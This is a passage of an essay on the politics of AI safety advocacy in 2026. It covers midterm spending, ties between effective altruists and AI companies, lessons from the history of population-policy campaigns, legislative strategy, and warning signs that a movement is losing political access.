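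Committees that opposed the industry on populist grounds had the best record, since all 11 candidates they campaigned against lost. But such a record may reflect the races a committee chose rather than its influence on them. The cryptocurrency industry's main committee boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. If each of the populist groups' 11 opponents already had a 90 per cent chance of losing, the groups would have had about a 31 per cent chance of a perfect record without changing a single vote. A national swing, which moves many races at once, would make a perfect record even more likely.

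The industry seems to have lost some of its power to frighten politicians. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished the election with just over $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its side was already changing tactics before election day because of a bipartisan backlash. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. None of this shows that supporting tests of advanced models won candidates votes.

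### Distance from the AI companies

On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion. The same day, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wanted humanists to take the lead instead.

His two charges need separate evidence. The first concerns financial and career ties, which are well documented. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Public First also relies on Anthropic for much of its support. These ties give people reasons to hold back criticism, but they don't prove that anyone has.

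Williams's second charge is about "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give control over its future to an all-powerful AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) called the belief mainstream among effective altruists and extremely unpopular with the public. He cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei had rejected the idea the week before, but Williams doubted him based on inference from Amodei's writing and on statements by other Anthropic leaders. If Teslo's estimate is even roughly right, opponents could do far more damage with it than with jokes about shrimp.

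Some AI safety groups attack Anthropic. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. This is evidence against the view that the whole field is captive, but it is a weak reply to Williams, because Hendrycks, who directs the Center, criticizes the utilitarian ideas he finds at AI companies.

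A conflict over legislation would be a better test. In October a draft bill leaked from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but he was not sure it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. A group that hoped for donations from Anthropic's staff might hesitate to make the same criticism.

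The nearest parallel in the population case is dependence on USAID. Some managers of family planning projects did less than the abortion rule allowed, without being ordered to, because they feared losing their grants. An AI safety group could similarly soften its criticism without a company asking it to.

IPPF could refuse USAID's terms because it already had other donors. AI safety groups would need to find such donors before breaking with the companies, which may be harder than it looks. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that the investments of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depended heavily on AI. He asked how likely the leading companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seemed,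 because money for AI safety would be less valuable if progress had stalled.

If advocates broke with the companies, they would also lose their knowledge of unreleased models and lose sympathetic employees who can object from inside. Their goals would probably shift toward stopping superintelligence, which would give them less reason to fund research on making it safe.

### Laws, parties and countries

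Presidents have repeatedly revoked and reinstated the Mexico City policy, but the Helms and Kemp-Kasten amendments have lasted because they are acts of Congress. AI safety's recent federal gains, the June order and the September accord, lack that protection, which is a good reason to seek legislation.

But the population case shows that some laws protect a programme much better than others. Congress has not cut the family planning budget for 16 years, yet in 2026 the administration planned to withhold or redirect almost all of it. A law requiring a federal agency to test AI models could fail in the same way if the president left the agency without staff. The law would be harder to undermine if people outside the federal government could enforce it, for instance if state attorneys general or injured people could sue the companies.

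State laws give advocates a second place to work, but a single act of Congress could override them all. Leading the Future and the White House both want such an act, and Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws in part. Advocates who treat state laws as insurance therefore have to defend them in Washington as well.

The population movement had friends in both parties in 1984, but they did not save it because neither party needed it. After the 1994 Cairo conference it had a firm place among Democrats, but Republicans won both houses of Congress two months later. If AI safety advocates work mostly with the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027, they will probably get bills written sooner, but they will be vulnerable whenever Republicans return to power. Keeping the support of both parties would require a smaller agenda. In September, for example, 28 organisations from the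 left and right jointly wrote to Trump asking him to publish the rules of a voluntary review, a much weaker measure than a binding limit on AI.

Commitments from other countries would help less, because foreign governments have little authority over American companies.

### Allies with their own reasons

Before joining an alliance, advocates could ask whether the ally would still support them once its own complaint was settled. If a town votes down a data centre and the company builds it in the next county, the neighbours have won, but the company still trains the same model a few months later. An artists' group that wins a copyright law may also see no reason to campaign for tests of dangerous models.

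McCoy would say that such complaints share a cause, which is that a few billionaires have too much power and no one to restrain them. If so, the alliance could outlast any single dispute. But someone who mainly objects to concentrated power might want anyone to be able to download the best models, which would alarm an advocate worried about biological weapons.

The alliance with feminists gave the population movement a new reason for family planning and supporters who voted, but slower population growth almost disappeared from the movement's official aims. People who cared mostly about women's health could call that a success. An AI safety advocate who makes a similar bargain might help win good laws on jobs and children's safety, then find that nobody is working to prevent human extinction any more. Alliances on one narrow demand, such as publishing test results, carry less of this risk,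 though they also build less loyalty.

### Signs that access is becoming fragile

What a president says is a poor guide to whether a movement is losing access. Reagan praised voluntary population programmes on the day his staff circulated a draft attacking the case for them, and Trump signed a safety accord 15 days after calling the danger a hoax. A single setback isn't conclusive either, since American population aid kept rising until 1985, years after the Ford Foundation closed its population programme. Several of the following signs together would be more worrying, and an outsider can check most of them.

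- Political staff write the policy, and the government's specialists get little time to comment. In 1984 the State Department had two weeks. For AI, the place to look is the review of new models before release, and whether the federal evaluation centre's scientists still design it.
- Experienced officials lose their posts or their part in decisions, as Richard Benedick did before the Mexico City conference. The evaluation centre has already lost one director within days and another within months.
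- The government stops publishing what it finds, so that advocates can no longer cite it. This has also happened at the centre.
- Opponents acquire voters. Candidates might begin to promise in primaries that they will fight AI safety groups, or churches and other membership organisations might ask them to.
- One party supplies nearly all the sponsors of AI safety bills. The new Congress will make this easy to count.
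- Deadlines pass and nothing happens. The companies that signed the accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.
- Organisations become more cautious than anyone has required, for example by dropping a subject from their reports or declining to comment on a company whose employees fund them.
- A main donor changes its leadership, as Ford and Rockefeller did before they ended their population programmes, or loses much of its wealth. Anthropic's share price, which anyone can now look up, gives some warning about the money that AI safety groups hope to receive from its staff.
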